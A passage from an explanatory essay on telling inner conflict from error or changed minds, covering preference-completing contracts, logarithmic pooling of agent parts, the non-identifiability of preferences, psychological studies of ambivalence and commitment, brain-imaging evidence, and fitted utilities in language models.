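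The contract could be a bad deal for one of them. If chances to leave anchovy come up much more often than chances to reach it, David will end up with anchovy much less often. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract, so that each concession takes effect only with some probability. They choose the probabilities so that the chance of ending up with anchovy stays the same.

We can check that it works. Suppose John and David start with cheese, and each offer is equally likely to be any of the other four toppings. The contract always binds John, and binds David with probability 2/3. Their chances of finishing with each topping are then:

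| Final topping | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4/64 | 1/64 |
| Pepperoni | 14/64 | 17/64 |
| Anchovy | 9/64 | 9/64 |
| Sausage | 37/64 | 37/64 |

The only change is that 3/64 of probability moves from mushroom to pepperoni. Each of them gains 3/64 on average, going from about 3.23 to 3.28.

Wentworth and Lorell call an agent's preferences *strongly incomplete* if, for some options A, B and C, the agent prefers A to B but has no preference between A and C or between B and C. They argue that a contract can always improve on strongly incomplete preferences, and that preferences that aren't strongly incomplete amount to maximising a utility function. If they are right, committees tend to become utility maximisers.

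The evening with the phone has this gap, with work as the third option. Under the matching contract, the comfort part accepts moves from scrolling to work, and the career part accepts moves from work to rest. The completed ranking is rest, work, scrolling, which the person already endorses. This suggests a less mysterious account of endorsed values, in which they are terms the parts could have agreed on.

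The contract matters only if the options come up separately. Suppose that on half of all evenings the neighbours are drilling, and the person is scrolling with only work as an alternative. On the other half, the person is working and could rest instead. A committee with vetoes makes no change on either kind of evening, so over one of each the career part gets 11 and the comfort part gets 3. With the contract, the person works on the first evening and rests on the second, so the career part gets 14 and the comfort part gets 8.

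Wentworth and Lorell admit that their members are strangely inconsistent, because they ignore the future when they consider a swap but plan for it when they sign the contract. The two note that this makes sense if a designer, or evolution, sets the preferences beforehand. The inconsistency also resembles that of Ainslie's person, who makes sensible plans and later forgets them. Another weakness is that the members may not find probabilities that suit them both unless they have similar beliefs about which offers will come up.

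The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that the argument depends on this short-sightedness. In his view, a committee that looked ahead could trade mushroom for anchovy because it could see an offer of pepperoni coming. It would end up with anchovy or pepperoni and still have no settled preference between them. A committee that can't look ahead will miss some improvements, but it won't know that it has missed them, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

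That leaves a far-sighted designer who is setting up a short-sighted agent. Thornley accepts that such a designer might complete the agent's preferences, but only if some situations are likelier than others. Suppose there are two equally likely situations. In one, choosing A means missing an improved version of A, and in the other, choosing B means missing an improved version of B. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of missing out is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. The designer gains nothing by making it always choose A. (Thornley has a practical interest in this, because he had proposed incomplete preferences as a way to build AI systems that can be shut down.)

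His objection seems right about what an agent must do. A person who can see that the drilling will stop at nine can start work at eight and decide about resting later, without first settling whether rest is better than work. But contracts are still useful to people who know they won't look ahead when the time comes.

Neither side explains the person's evening on the phone. Wentworth and Lorell say that the members could end up with an outcome they would all trade for another only if bargaining broke down. Bargaining has broken down in this person, and a theory of what successful bargainers agree on can't be used to measure how bad the breakdown is.

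### The welfare gap

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) proposes a numerical measure of how well each part fares. It represents a part as a probability distribution over outcomes, in which the outcomes the part favours have high probability. This idea comes from active inference, a theory in which agents act to bring about what they predict.

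To combine the parts, they use *logarithmic pooling*. Each part i gives outcome o a probability Pᵢ(o), and has a weight βᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. The whole agent's distribution is

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

where Z is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two equally weighted parts, we multiply their probabilities for each outcome, take the square root and rescale. Any part with a positive weight can veto an outcome by giving it a probability of zero.

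Part i's welfare from an outcome is log Pᵢ(o), so it does better when the outcome is one to which it gave a high probability. Its *welfare gap* is its average welfare under the whole agent's distribution minus its average welfare under its own:

Δᵢ = E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ] = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ)

E is an average over the distribution in its subscript. H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is and is zero when one outcome is certain. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly Pᵢ predicts outcomes drawn from P and is zero when the two are the same. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A positive gap means the part does better in the group than it would if it had sole control.

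Suppose the phone is broken, so the person can only work or rest. The career part gives these options probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the comfort part gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With equal weights, the two parts' probabilities multiply to 0.16 for each option, so each has a pooled probability of 0.5.

Now suppose the phone works and the week has been so terrible that even the career part mostly wants rest. The career part gives work, rest and scrolling probabilities of 0.08, 0.90 and 0.02, while the comfort part gives them 0.02, 0.90 and 0.08. The square roots of the products are 0.04, 0.90 and 0.04, which add up to 0.98. After rescaling, the pooled probabilities are about 0.041, 0.918 and 0.041.

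| Case | H(Pᵢ) | H(P) | KL(P‖Pᵢ) | Gap for each part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken phone | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.223 | −0.416 |
| Terrible week | 0.375 | 0.339 | 0.020 | +0.016 |

Both parts lose about 0.416 nats with the broken phone and gain about 0.016 after the terrible week. The career part gains because 0.018 of the probability it had put on work moves to rest, which it likes more, and this adds 0.044 nats. Another 0.021 moves to scrolling, which it likes less, and this subtracts 0.029 nats. The comfort part gains in the same way from the probability it had put on scrolling.

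### When every part can gain

With only two outcomes, two parts that differ can't both come out ahead. If part i gives the first outcome probability xᵢ and the pool gives it x, the gap simplifies to

Δᵢ = (x − xᵢ) × log(xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ))

The pool always lies between the two parts. If they favour different outcomes, it moves each away from its favourite, so both lose. If they favour the same outcome, the more moderate part gains and the more extreme one loses. For example, parts that give work 0.6 and 0.9 have a pool of about 0.79, and their gaps are +0.075 and −0.250. Lee and colleagues prove that no choice of positive weights lets one part gain without the other losing.

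With three or more outcomes, they show that any number of parts can all gain, as long as no part has all the weight. Their construction resembles the terrible week. Every part gives a high probability to one shared outcome and a small probability to a private favourite. Pooling then removes most of the probability on the private favourites.

The result depends on how the parts combine. *Linear pooling* averages their probabilities, which is the same as drawing a part at random and letting it decide. Lee and colleagues prove that under linear pooling, no part can gain unless another loses. The average of different distributions is more spread out than those distributions are on average, and the divergence term can only lower the gaps further. After the terrible week, the average is 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, and each part loses 0.042 nats instead of gaining 0.016.

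This does not necessarily count against the random ballot, a form of linear pooling that Ngo had favoured for settling values. The welfare gap compares how a part fares when it shares control with how it would fare with sole control, so a part can lose by sharing and still be much better off than it is now. When we compared a random ballot with an evening of scrolling, for example, both parts gained from the ballot.

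Lee and colleagues show that for any number of parts from two upwards, some sets of parts can't form a group in which every part gains. At least one part in such a set loses, whatever positive weights the parts have.

A part can also gain while one of its own sub-parts loses. The career part after the terrible week can be divided into two equally weighted sub-parts. One strongly dislikes scrolling and gives work, rest and scrolling probabilities of about 0.081, 0.914 and 0.005. The other is more tolerant and gives them 0.075, 0.849 and 0.075. Pooling the two gives back the original career part, so the person behaves as before. The career part still gains 0.016 nats, but the sub-part that dislikes scrolling loses 0.088 and the tolerant one gains 0.168. Lee and colleagues prove that in any group where everyone gains, one member can always be split so that not everyone gains, without changing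 what the group does.

### Whether log-probability measures welfare

Training adjusts a language model to give higher log-probability to the text in its training data, so Lee and colleagues treat log-probability as the utility that training has built in. Adding up the parts' utilities, as welfare economists often do, then leads directly to logarithmic pooling.

This is a better reason to say that training optimises the whole network's log-probability on real text than to score a hypothetical part by the log-probability it gives to the whole network's outputs. Training never calculates that score, and a part that scored badly on it might still help the network predict text.

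Treating probabilities as preferences is a problem when applied to people, because they can expect things they don't want. Someone may be 90% sure that they will scroll tonight and dread it. A part that expects the application to fail would be counted as having high welfare when it failed. We could stipulate that a part's probabilities represent only what it favours, not what it expects, but then we would need another way to find them.

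We could start from utilities and convert them to probabilities. The usual method, softmax, raises e to the power of each utility and rescales the results to add up to 1. If we apply it to the original evening's numbers and pool the parts equally, the person works with probability 0.27, rests with 0.72 and scrolls with 0.01. The formula works for any distribution P, so we can also calculate the gap for any other way of spending the evening.

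| What the person does | Career part's gap | Comfort part's gap |
|---|---|---|
| Scrolls for certain | −8.98 | −4.96 |
| Rests for certain | −5.98 | +0.04 |
| Works for certain | +0.02 | −7.96 |
| Follows the pool | −4.43 | −2.15 |

Moving from scrolling to rest raises the gaps by 3 and 5, the same gains as before, because the welfare gap changes only the baseline. It measures how far each part is from the outcome it would get if it alone decided, so at least one part will often be below zero even when no other choice would help one part without hurting another.

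The pooled result also still depends on the arbitrary scale of each part's utilities. If we double the career part's utilities, the pool changes from a 0.72 probability of resting to a 0.88 probability of working. Log-probability gives the parts a common unit, but we chose that unit when we turned utilities into probabilities.

Comparing a part with its own distribution also gives an odd result, because the part can gain even when no conflict has been resolved. Suppose the career part gives work a probability of 0.8 and rest 0.2, and we pool it equally with a more extreme version of itself that gives work about 0.985. The pool gives work a probability of 0.94, and the original part gains 0.196 nats, twelve times what it gained after the terrible week.

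The part gains because its welfare would be highest if work were certain, while its own distribution has it resting a fifth of the time. If the part wants an 80:20 mixture of work and rest, moving closer to certain work shouldn't count as a gain. If it wants to work all the time, its distribution means it works unreliably, and the gain is mostly an improvement in reliability. The welfare gap scores outcomes as if the part wants to work all the time, but sets the baseline as if it wants the 80:20 mixture.

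### The same behaviour from different parts

Even if log-probability were a perfect measure of welfare, we would still have to know what the parts are. Lee and colleagues prove that a distribution P can be factored into as many different parts as we like if it gives every outcome a nonzero probability. For two equally weighted parts, we can choose almost any distribution Q for one and give the other probabilities proportional to P²/Q.

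Here are four ways to factor a person who works on half of all evenings and rests on the other half.

| First part (work, rest) | Second part (work, rest) | Gap for each part |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | −0.04 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.8 | −0.42 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.99 | −2.25 |

In the top row, the person has no inner conflict and likes variety. In the bottom row, two fanatical parts of the person have reached a stalemate. The person behaves the same way in all four cases, so we can't use the welfare gap to measure how conflicted they are unless we already know which row describes them.

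Fixing some of the parts in advance doesn't help much, because Lee and colleagues show that we can usually add at least two more parts to any we have fixed and still get the right total. They present their results as constraints on any parts that exist, and say that a factoring need not match anything identifiable inside a trained model. That is fair, but it means we can't use the theorems to find the parts.

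We could learn something about the conflict by changing the weights. Suppose an encouraging email from the funder strengthens the career part, raising its weight from 0.5 to 0.75. The chance of working would rise to 0.55 if the second row is right and to 0.67 if the third is. But we don't observe the weights, so a rise to 0.67 could come from moderately opposed parts and a large change in weight, or from fanatical parts and a small change. With more outcomes, the pattern of changes would show what the parts disagree about, but still not how strongly.

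To find that out, we would need to see a part acting almost alone. We could look at the weeks after the deadline, if the career part has nothing urgent to push for then. If the person rests on about 80 evenings in 100 during those weeks, this supports the third row, provided the comfort part wants the same things when nothing opposes it.

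## Telling inner conflict from error in people

Even a complete record of this person's evenings, with and without a deadline, would not show whether they like scrolling, hate it or don't care. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even an observer who can perfectly predict what the person would do in every possible situation could not tell from this what the person wants.

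The wasted evening has at least three explanations. The person may be in conflict, wanting to rest while something else in them works against it. They may have a stable ranking that puts rest first but make errors in acting on it, which we can call noise. Or they may have planned to rest and then sincerely changed their mind. Consistency indices can give the same score in all three cases.

### One policy, three sets of values

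Armstrong and Mindermann split an agent into two pieces. A *reward function*, R, gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, and represents what the agent wants. A *planner*, p, is whatever turns those wants into behaviour, including the agent's biases and blunders. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the *policy*, π, which lists what the agent does in each situation:

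p(R) = π

The observer knows π and is trying to work out R. In our example, the person scrolls when the funder's website is working and rests when it is down. Here are three pairs of planner and reward function that fit this behavior.

| Reading | How the person decides | Rewards, website working | Rewards, website down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | Takes the highest reward | Scroll 1, others 0 | Rest 1, scroll 0 |
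| Fully anti-rational | Takes the lowest reward | Scroll −1, others 0 | Rest −1, scroll 0 |
| Indifferent | Ignores the rewards | All 0 | All 0 |

The first reading gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does. The second reverses both the rewards and the way of choosing, and the two reversals cancel out. In the third, the planner produces the same behaviour whatever the rewards are, so we could replace the zeros with any values. This shows that every reward function fits every policy, as long as we are free to choose the planner.

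An AI that picked the wrong reading could do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result about agents that know nothing about the reward function. Whatever such an agent does, there is some reward function for which it falls short of the best outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

The obvious reply is that two of these readings are silly, and that a sensible observer would prefer the simplest explanation. The more surprising part of the paper is that simplicity doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a thing, which mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity. The proof goes roughly like this:

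1. Any pair that fits is enough to produce the policy, because we can run the planner on the reward function. So no fitting pair can have a much shorter description than the policy itself.
2. Given the policy, a programmer can construct any of the three readings in a few extra lines. For the first, the program gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then takes the highest reward.
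3. All three readings are therefore within a few lines of the shortest possible description.

The correct reading, whichever it is, has a similar problem. If we reverse both its reward function and its planner, we get the same behaviour from a program only slightly longer. So we can't use simplicity to determine even whether someone loves or hates rest.

The proof has two limits. First, what counts as "a few lines" depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the correct reading was a single character. Second, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the silly readings are close to the shortest, but they only argue that the sensible one isn't, because it needs a great deal of detail about human bias. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect how much people will pay for things. This effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full description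 of the planner would have to include how much stronger it is.

People nevertheless judge one another's motives all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans share some assumptions about what people want and the mistakes they make, and that these assumptions can't come from observation alone. For instance, we assume that someone who calls an evening wasted probably didn't enjoy it much.

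Talking to the person doesn't by itself get around the theorem, because what they would say is also part of their policy. An anti-rational person who wanted to be understood would tell us the opposite of the truth. Any method of telling conflict from error therefore has to assume something, and some assumptions are much more plausible than others.

### Asking people whether they are torn

The mildest assumption is that people can roughly report what they like and dislike. Even then, a single scale from "very bad" to "very good" is a poor way to ask. In Priester and Petty's (1996) example, if Hamlet had rated suicide as neutral, his answer would have hidden how torn he was, and someone who had never thought about suicide might have given the same rating.

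Psychologists therefore ask two questions. In the wording that Schneider and Schwarz (2017), in *Mixed feelings*, recommend, people think about the positive aspects of something and rate how positive they are, then do the same for the negative aspects. If P is the positive rating and N is the negative one, the Griffin index of ambivalence is

(P + N)/2 − |P − N|

The first term is larger when the feelings are stronger, and the second subtracts the difference between the two ratings. Someone who gives ratings of 4 and 3 scores 3.5 − 1 = 2.5. Someone who gives 6 and 0 scores 3 − 6 = −3, although their average rating is nearly as high.

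Suppose the person with the phone rates rest at 5 and 4 while the application is open in another tab, and at 5 and 1 when the website is down. Their index falls from 3.5 to −1. That would support the idea that guilt about the application spoils their rest, and we could get this evidence without watching them choose anything.

The Griffin index simplifies to (3W − S)/2, where W is the weaker rating and S the stronger. Oddly, this gives a score of 0 both to a person with no feelings at all and to someone with ratings of 6 and 2. Other formulas rank people differently. On the Griffin index, someone with ratings of 4 and 3 is more ambivalent than someone with 6 and 3, by 2.5 to 1.5. Some researchers multiply the two ratings instead, which reverses the order, with scores of 12 and 18. Others use only the weaker rating, which gives both people a score of 3.

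*Ambivalence versus Valence* raises a more practical problem. In samples where most people like the thing more than they dislike it, the stronger rating is nearly always the positive one, P. The index then becomes (3N − P)/2, which rises with dislike and falls with liking. A researcher might report that ambivalent people are less satisfied with their lives when the data show only that people with more negative attitudes are less satisfied. The paper recommends entering the two ratings separately in a regression, which gave more informative and often simpler models with 286 American and 126 Chinese participants.

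To tell conflict from a change of mind, we need both ratings to be high at the same moment. If someone's positive and negative ratings of rest are 6 and 1 in the morning, but 1 and 6 in the evening, they score −1.5 both times, so they were never very ambivalent. But if we average each rating over the day before using the formula, both averages are 3.5 and the score is also 3.5, which makes the person look ambivalent.

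Noise is harder to rule out. Random errors in the middle of a scale tend to cancel out when we ask repeatedly, but someone whose true negative rating is 0 can only err upwards. If they answer 0, 1 and 2 equally often, their average is 1, so they look slightly torn about rest even though they wholeheartedly favour it.

Schneider and Schwarz also distinguish having opposing evaluations of something from feeling conflicted about it. Someone may love curry, hate the heartburn it gives them, and order it without feeling torn. It therefore makes sense to ask people directly whether they feel torn, as well as calculating the index.

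At least some ambivalence doesn't seem to be a passing stage on the way to changing one's mind. If it always were, ambivalence should predict which attitudes shift later, but Luttrell, Petty and Briñol, in *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, describe the earlier evidence for this as mixed.

### Goals that get in each other's way

The Griffin index deals with one thing at a time, but the person with the phone likes both finishing applications and being rested, and the conflict is between the two. Emmons and King (1988), in *Conflict among personal strivings*, measured such conflicts in 88 undergraduates over two studies. Each student listed 15 "personal strivings", things they typically tried to do, and rated how much the strivings in each of the 105 possible pairs conflicted. One conflicting pair was trying to keep relationships equal and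 trying to dominate and manipulate people.

Students whose strivings conflicted more reported more negative feelings and more physical complaints. They were also less likely to act on the conflicting strivings, but spent more time thinking about them. This last result is the most relevant here, because a busy person has to drop some goals but needn't brood about them. Brooding without acting looks a lot like the stand-off over the application.

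Emmons had found something similar in *Personal Strivings*, where participants recorded their moods and thoughts on 84 occasions over three weeks. People with more conflict between their strivings had more negative moods. But life satisfaction depended most on how important people's strivings were to them and on how much pursuing one striving helped with the others.

Later studies have mostly had similar results. A 2017 meta-analysis by Joanna Gray, Daniel Ozer and Robert Rosenthal found that people with more goal conflict tended to have more distress and lower wellbeing. But these are correlations. A depressed person may find everything exhausting and so report that their goals get in one another's way. Emmons and King followed students up a year later and found that earlier conflict predicted physical complaints, which makes it less likely that the complaints came first. A lasting tendency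 to worry could still cause both.

Gorges and Grund, who reviewed this field, distinguish conflicts over limited resources, such as time and money, from conflicts between goals that are incompatible in themselves. Work and rest compete for one evening, and a second free evening would remove most of the problem, but more time would not solve the student's problem about equality and domination. Plenty of people have more goals than hours and are content with their priorities, so a high score for resource conflict doesn't by itself mean that someone is self-unaligned.

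Two goals can also help and hinder each other. Resting tonight takes time from the application but improves the work tomorrow. On a single scale from harmful to helpful, these effects could cancel out and make the goals look unrelated. Researchers can avoid this by asking about help and hindrance separately, just as one attitude scale was split into two.

If the person's goals really conflict, the same pairs should clash each time we ask, and the person should think about those goals a lot but do little about them. If the ratings are noise, different pairs will clash each time. If the person has changed their mind, one of the goals should lose importance or drop off the list, and the conflict should disappear. Emmons and King found that students' scores were fairly stable over the year. This counts against pure noise, although a gloomy temperament could also produce stable scores.

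### Paying to lose an option

A follower of Samuelson may give little weight to people's reports, because making them requires no sacrifice. Commitments are harder to dismiss, because they are choices. Somebody who expects to choose well tonight has no reason to lock their phone this morning, and has a reason not to, since they might need it. If they pay for the lock anyway, they presumably expect to do something tonight that they now want to prevent.

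Slips could also justify a lock, but the lock is worth less. In the earlier example of bargaining with one's future selves, at eight in the morning resting was worth 1.14 and scrolling 0.75. A lock is therefore worth 0.39 to somebody who is sure they will scroll if they can. If they would scroll only by accident, on one evening in ten, it is worth about 0.04. And if they think they will change their mind only for a good reason, they shouldn't want a lock at all.

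Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested whether people would accept a commitment that offered no other benefit. They surveyed 1,777 current or former clients of a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. A month later, the bank offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account that blocked withdrawals until they reached a date or savings amount they had chosen. The account paid 4% interest, the same as an ordinary one. Of the 710 clients, 202 (28.4%) opened the account. Most of them also paid a small fee for a locked savings box to which only the bank had the key.

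After a year, average savings had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more among clients assigned to the offer than in a control group. That difference was about 80% of what clients had in the bank beforehand, but it was significant only at the 10% level. The researchers also sent marketers to encourage a third group to save in ordinary accounts. Average savings grew by 288 pesos more in the offer group than in this third group, a difference that could easily have been chance. The difference was clearer in the share of clients who increased their savings, which was 5.6 percentage points higher in the offer group than among those who only had the encouraging visit.

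The survey also lets us compare conflict with noise. It asked clients whether they would prefer 200 pesos now or a larger sum in a month, then asked them to make the same choice between six and seven months from now. About 27.5% were less patient about the present than the future, the pattern that would make a commitment useful. Another 19.8% reversed in the opposite direction, which Ashraf and colleagues think was mostly noise. If random errors are equally likely in both directions, most of the 27.5% could be noise too, leaving only about eight percentage points for a real conflict between present and future.

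Yet women who were less patient about the present than about the future were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open the account, while the opposite reversal didn't predict whether they opened one. Noise alone wouldn't produce that difference. But the result was again significant only at the 10% level, the effect for men was small and uncertain, and similar questions about rice and ice cream didn't predict who opened an account.

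A woman might also open the account to keep money from her husband or relatives, not because of any inner conflict. Ashraf and colleagues point out that married women were no more likely than single women to open the account, and that wives in this region usually manage the money. But single women there often live with their extended families, so some may still have been protecting their savings from other people.

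### Limits on a phone

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) studied behavior closer to the evening with the phone. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for a total of about two and a half hours a day.

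The researchers gave a random 60% of participants a function for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes took effect only the next day, so participants couldn't raise a limit when it became annoying. Nobody received money for setting limits, but 78% of those who had the function were still using limits tight enough to matter in the final weeks of the study. Over 12 weeks, the function reduced their use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants who had the function would give up $4.20 to keep it for three more weeks.

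Participants set limits for the next day, but most could override them, sometimes after a short wait, and they often did. If everyone had kept to their limits, the limits would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day across all apps. About half of the time they saved on the six apps went to other apps on the phone.

Random error doesn't explain this well, because the mistakes went one way. When the researchers asked about the previous three weeks, 42% of participants said they had used their phone the right amount and only 0.5% said too little. The rest, more than half, said too much. If people were simply bad at carrying out their plans, we would expect far more of them to wish they had spent longer on Instagram. (They may have been giving the respectable answer, but that wouldn't explain why so many kept the limits.)

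A more interesting alternative is that people change their minds. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who plans to give his land to the peasants when he inherits it. He expects to become more conservative with age, so he signs a document now that his later self can't revoke. He is binding himself against a sincere change of mind, and his later self would resent the document and tear it up if he could. Allcott's participants, by contrast, could have dropped their limits on any day, starting the next day, and most of them didn't. They still wanted to use their phones less in the future, even though they kept using them more than they had planned.

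In a second treatment, Allcott and colleagues paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants cut 56 minutes a day, and in the three weeks after the payments ended they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less, which suggests that use is partly habit. Using a mathematical model that combines these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the use of these apps, or 48 minutes a day.

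The 31% estimate is much less certain than the 22-minute one because it assumes, among other things, that habits decay at a constant rate and that demand changes linearly. The participants were volunteers, younger and more educated than Americans in general, and the study took place at the start of the coronavirus pandemic.

### Commitments taken by mistake

Someone might accept a commitment because they misunderstood it, or because they felt it would be rude to refuse a visitor. Politeness may explain some of the accounts in the Philippine study, since marketers visited clients in person and half of the accounts received no deposits after the minimum opening deposit of 100 pesos. When 110 of the accounts reached their chosen date, the owners of 109 left the money in, but many accounts held so little that this is limited evidence of support for the commitment.

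Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, found a cleverer way to detect mistakes. They offered people contracts that would penalise them for going to the gym too rarely, and others that would penalise them for going too often. Many people accepted the first kind, and about half of those also accepted the second. Hardly anyone needs help both to exercise more and to exercise less, so many of those who accepted both must have been confused about what the contracts were worth to them, or have felt that they ought to say yes. Accepting a contract also had little to do with other measures of how inconsistent people were over time.

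This is a serious problem for studies that count how many people accept an unfamiliar contract once. Allcott and colleagues give three reasons to think it affects their study less. Participants set their limits repeatedly and kept them for 12 weeks. A separate method, based on how much people valued the payments for using their phones less, indicated even larger self-control problems. And people who used the limits more also scored higher on questions about phone addiction and wanting to cut down, whereas the gym study found no comparable link. I find the first reason the most convincing, since politeness to a researcher probably wears off in less than three months. But the surveys walked participants through setting limits that matched their stated ideals, and the researchers expect the limits would have had a smaller effect without this guidance.

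Even a person who needs a commitment may choose the wrong one. John's *When Commitment Fails* shows that commitments benefit people who fully understand their self-control problem but can harm people who only partly understand it. In the earlier example, scrolling is worth 3 to the person at eight in the evening and resting is worth 2, so they need a penalty above 1 to make them rest. If in the morning they underestimate the temptation and set the penalty at 0.5, scrolling is still worth 2.5, so they scroll and incur the penalty as well. In John's savings experiment, also in the Philippines, 55% of the people who took up a commitment with a penalty they had chosen themselves defaulted.

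Someone who makes no commitment may still have an inner conflict they haven't noticed. In the phone study, participants without limits or payments underestimated their future use by about 4%, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their past use. Someone who repeatedly fails to foresee a conflict wouldn't think to guard against it, for example by buying a lock.

### Conflict signals in the brain

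Another option is to look for the competing motives while they compete. In 2001 the psychologist Matthew Botvinick and his co-authors proposed a measure of conflict between two responses that a person can't make at once. In the simplest case, it is the product of how active each response is:

conflict = a₁ × a₂

If two responses have activations of 0.9 and 0.1, the conflict is 0.09. If both are at 0.5, it is 0.25. When the activations must add up to 1, conflict can't exceed 0.25, and the measure reflects only how evenly matched the responses are. But if they can vary independently, two strong impulses at 0.9 give 0.81, and two weak ones at 0.1 give 0.01. This is the difference we couldn't see in the person who works on half of all evenings, who might have been easy-going or deeply conflicted.

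Botvinick and his co-authors thought that a region near the front of the brain, the anterior cingulate cortex, monitors this kind of conflict. Much of the evidence came from the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in. It is harder to say "red" when the word printed in red is "green", and the region is more active on those trials. People are also less distracted by a mismatch just after dealing with another, as we would expect if detecting conflict made them concentrate.

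But the same region is also active when people make errors, are surprised or take a long time to decide, so activity there is weak evidence of conflict. Conflict between responses also differs from conflict between values. People doing the Stroop task want to name the ink color, and their habit of reading the word gets in the way, but they don't feel torn about which to do.

If we could measure the activations, a person in conflict would have two strong ones for as long as both options were available. In a change of mind, one would fall as the other rose, and then stay low. Noise in the movement, such as a thumb landing on the wrong icon, needs no rival activation beforehand, but noise earlier in the decision could briefly make a weak alternative look strong. We would need to see two strong activations on many evenings before ruling that out.

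### One valuation system or two

A more ambitious claim is that different brain systems favor different choices. In 2004 Samuel McClure, David Laibson and their co-authors scanned people who were choosing between smaller, sooner gift certificates and larger, later ones. Several regions associated with reward, including the ventral striatum, were more active when one of the certificates was available the same day. Parts of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex responded to all the choices, and when they were relatively more active, people tended to wait. McClure and his co-authors concluded that one system responds mainly to immediate rewards and another treats immediate and later rewards more evenly, which looked like a neural version of the impulsive self and the patient one.

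Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher challenged this in 2007. People chose between $20 now and a larger sum later while having their brains scanned. From these choices, Kable and Glimcher worked out how quickly each person's valuation of money fell as the delay grew. If the reward regions belonged to an impatient system, their activity should have fallen faster than the person's valuations. It fell at about the same rate, steeply in impatient people and gently in patient ones. These regions seemed to track how much the person valued each option, whether it came now or later.

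That also gives a simple explanation of the earlier result. People value a reward more when they can have it today, so a single system that tracks value will be more active for immediate rewards. McClure's comparison couldn't separate the effect of immediacy from the effect of higher value.

Later studies have mostly favoured a shared value signal that other brain regions can influence, and the simple theory of an impatient emotional system competing with a patient rational one has lost most of its support. In 2009 Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel scanned dieters who were choosing snacks. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that tracks value, reflected both taste and health in the dieters with good self-control, but mainly taste in the others. In 2010 Bernd Figner and his co-authors disrupted the left lateral prefrontal cortex with magnetic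 pulses. People then chose immediate rewards more often, although they rated the rewards just as attractive as before. The region seems to help people act on their valuations rather than produce competing ones.

Finding a single value in a brain scan doesn't rule out inner parts. If the brain combines competing wants into one value before acting, a scan of the result will show only that value. Finding two systems wouldn't have settled the question either, since two systems can agree.

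Better evidence of conflict at a single moment would be separate signals for the application and for rest that both stay strong after the person has started scrolling. Noise alone would make a single signal vary around a stable ranking, while a change of mind would move that signal to a new ranking, where it would stay.

Ainslie describes conflict between one person's preferences at different times. A single valuation system can produce this conflict, but a single scan wouldn't show it. A researcher would have to scan the person in the morning and again in the evening to see the disagreement, then once more the next morning to check that they hadn't simply changed their mind.

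## Whether language models conflict with themselves

Researchers can, in effect, ask a language model the same question a thousand times without it remembering its earlier answers, which they can't do with a person. With some models, they can also inspect the internal activity behind each answer. This should make it easier to tell conflict from error in models than in people. But researchers disagree about what happens as models become more capable. Some think models settle into one consistent set of values, which might be the wrong ones. Others think models stay divided, or just erratic.

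### Fitting one utility function to a model's choices

The best-known evidence for consistency is *Utility Engineering* (2025). Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to reply with only "A" or "B". In most experiments the researchers asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options.

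This gives a probability that the model picks outcome x over outcome y. To turn the probabilities into utilities, they assumed that the utility of each outcome varies around an average μ with variance σ², so that

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts a gap measured in standard deviations into a probability.

Suppose a model picks rest over scrolling 84% of the time, and scrolling over work 69% of the time. If every variance is 0.5, the square root in the formula is 1, and the averages are about 1 and 0.5 apart. The model should then pick rest over work with probability Φ(1.5), or 93%. If it picks rest over work only 30% of the time, no averages and variances fit all three percentages, because the first two require rest to have a higher average than work, and the formula then always gives rest more than 50%.

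Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted utilities on comparisons they had held back, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of options formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing at random within each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. The researchers could also estimate the utilities from the models' internal activity, again more accurately in larger models. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

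These results fit the view that an agent's values are whatever best matches its behavior, since one preference ordering matches most of these choices. But they don't show that a model has no parts, because a committee that always reaches the same compromise will also produce a single ordering.

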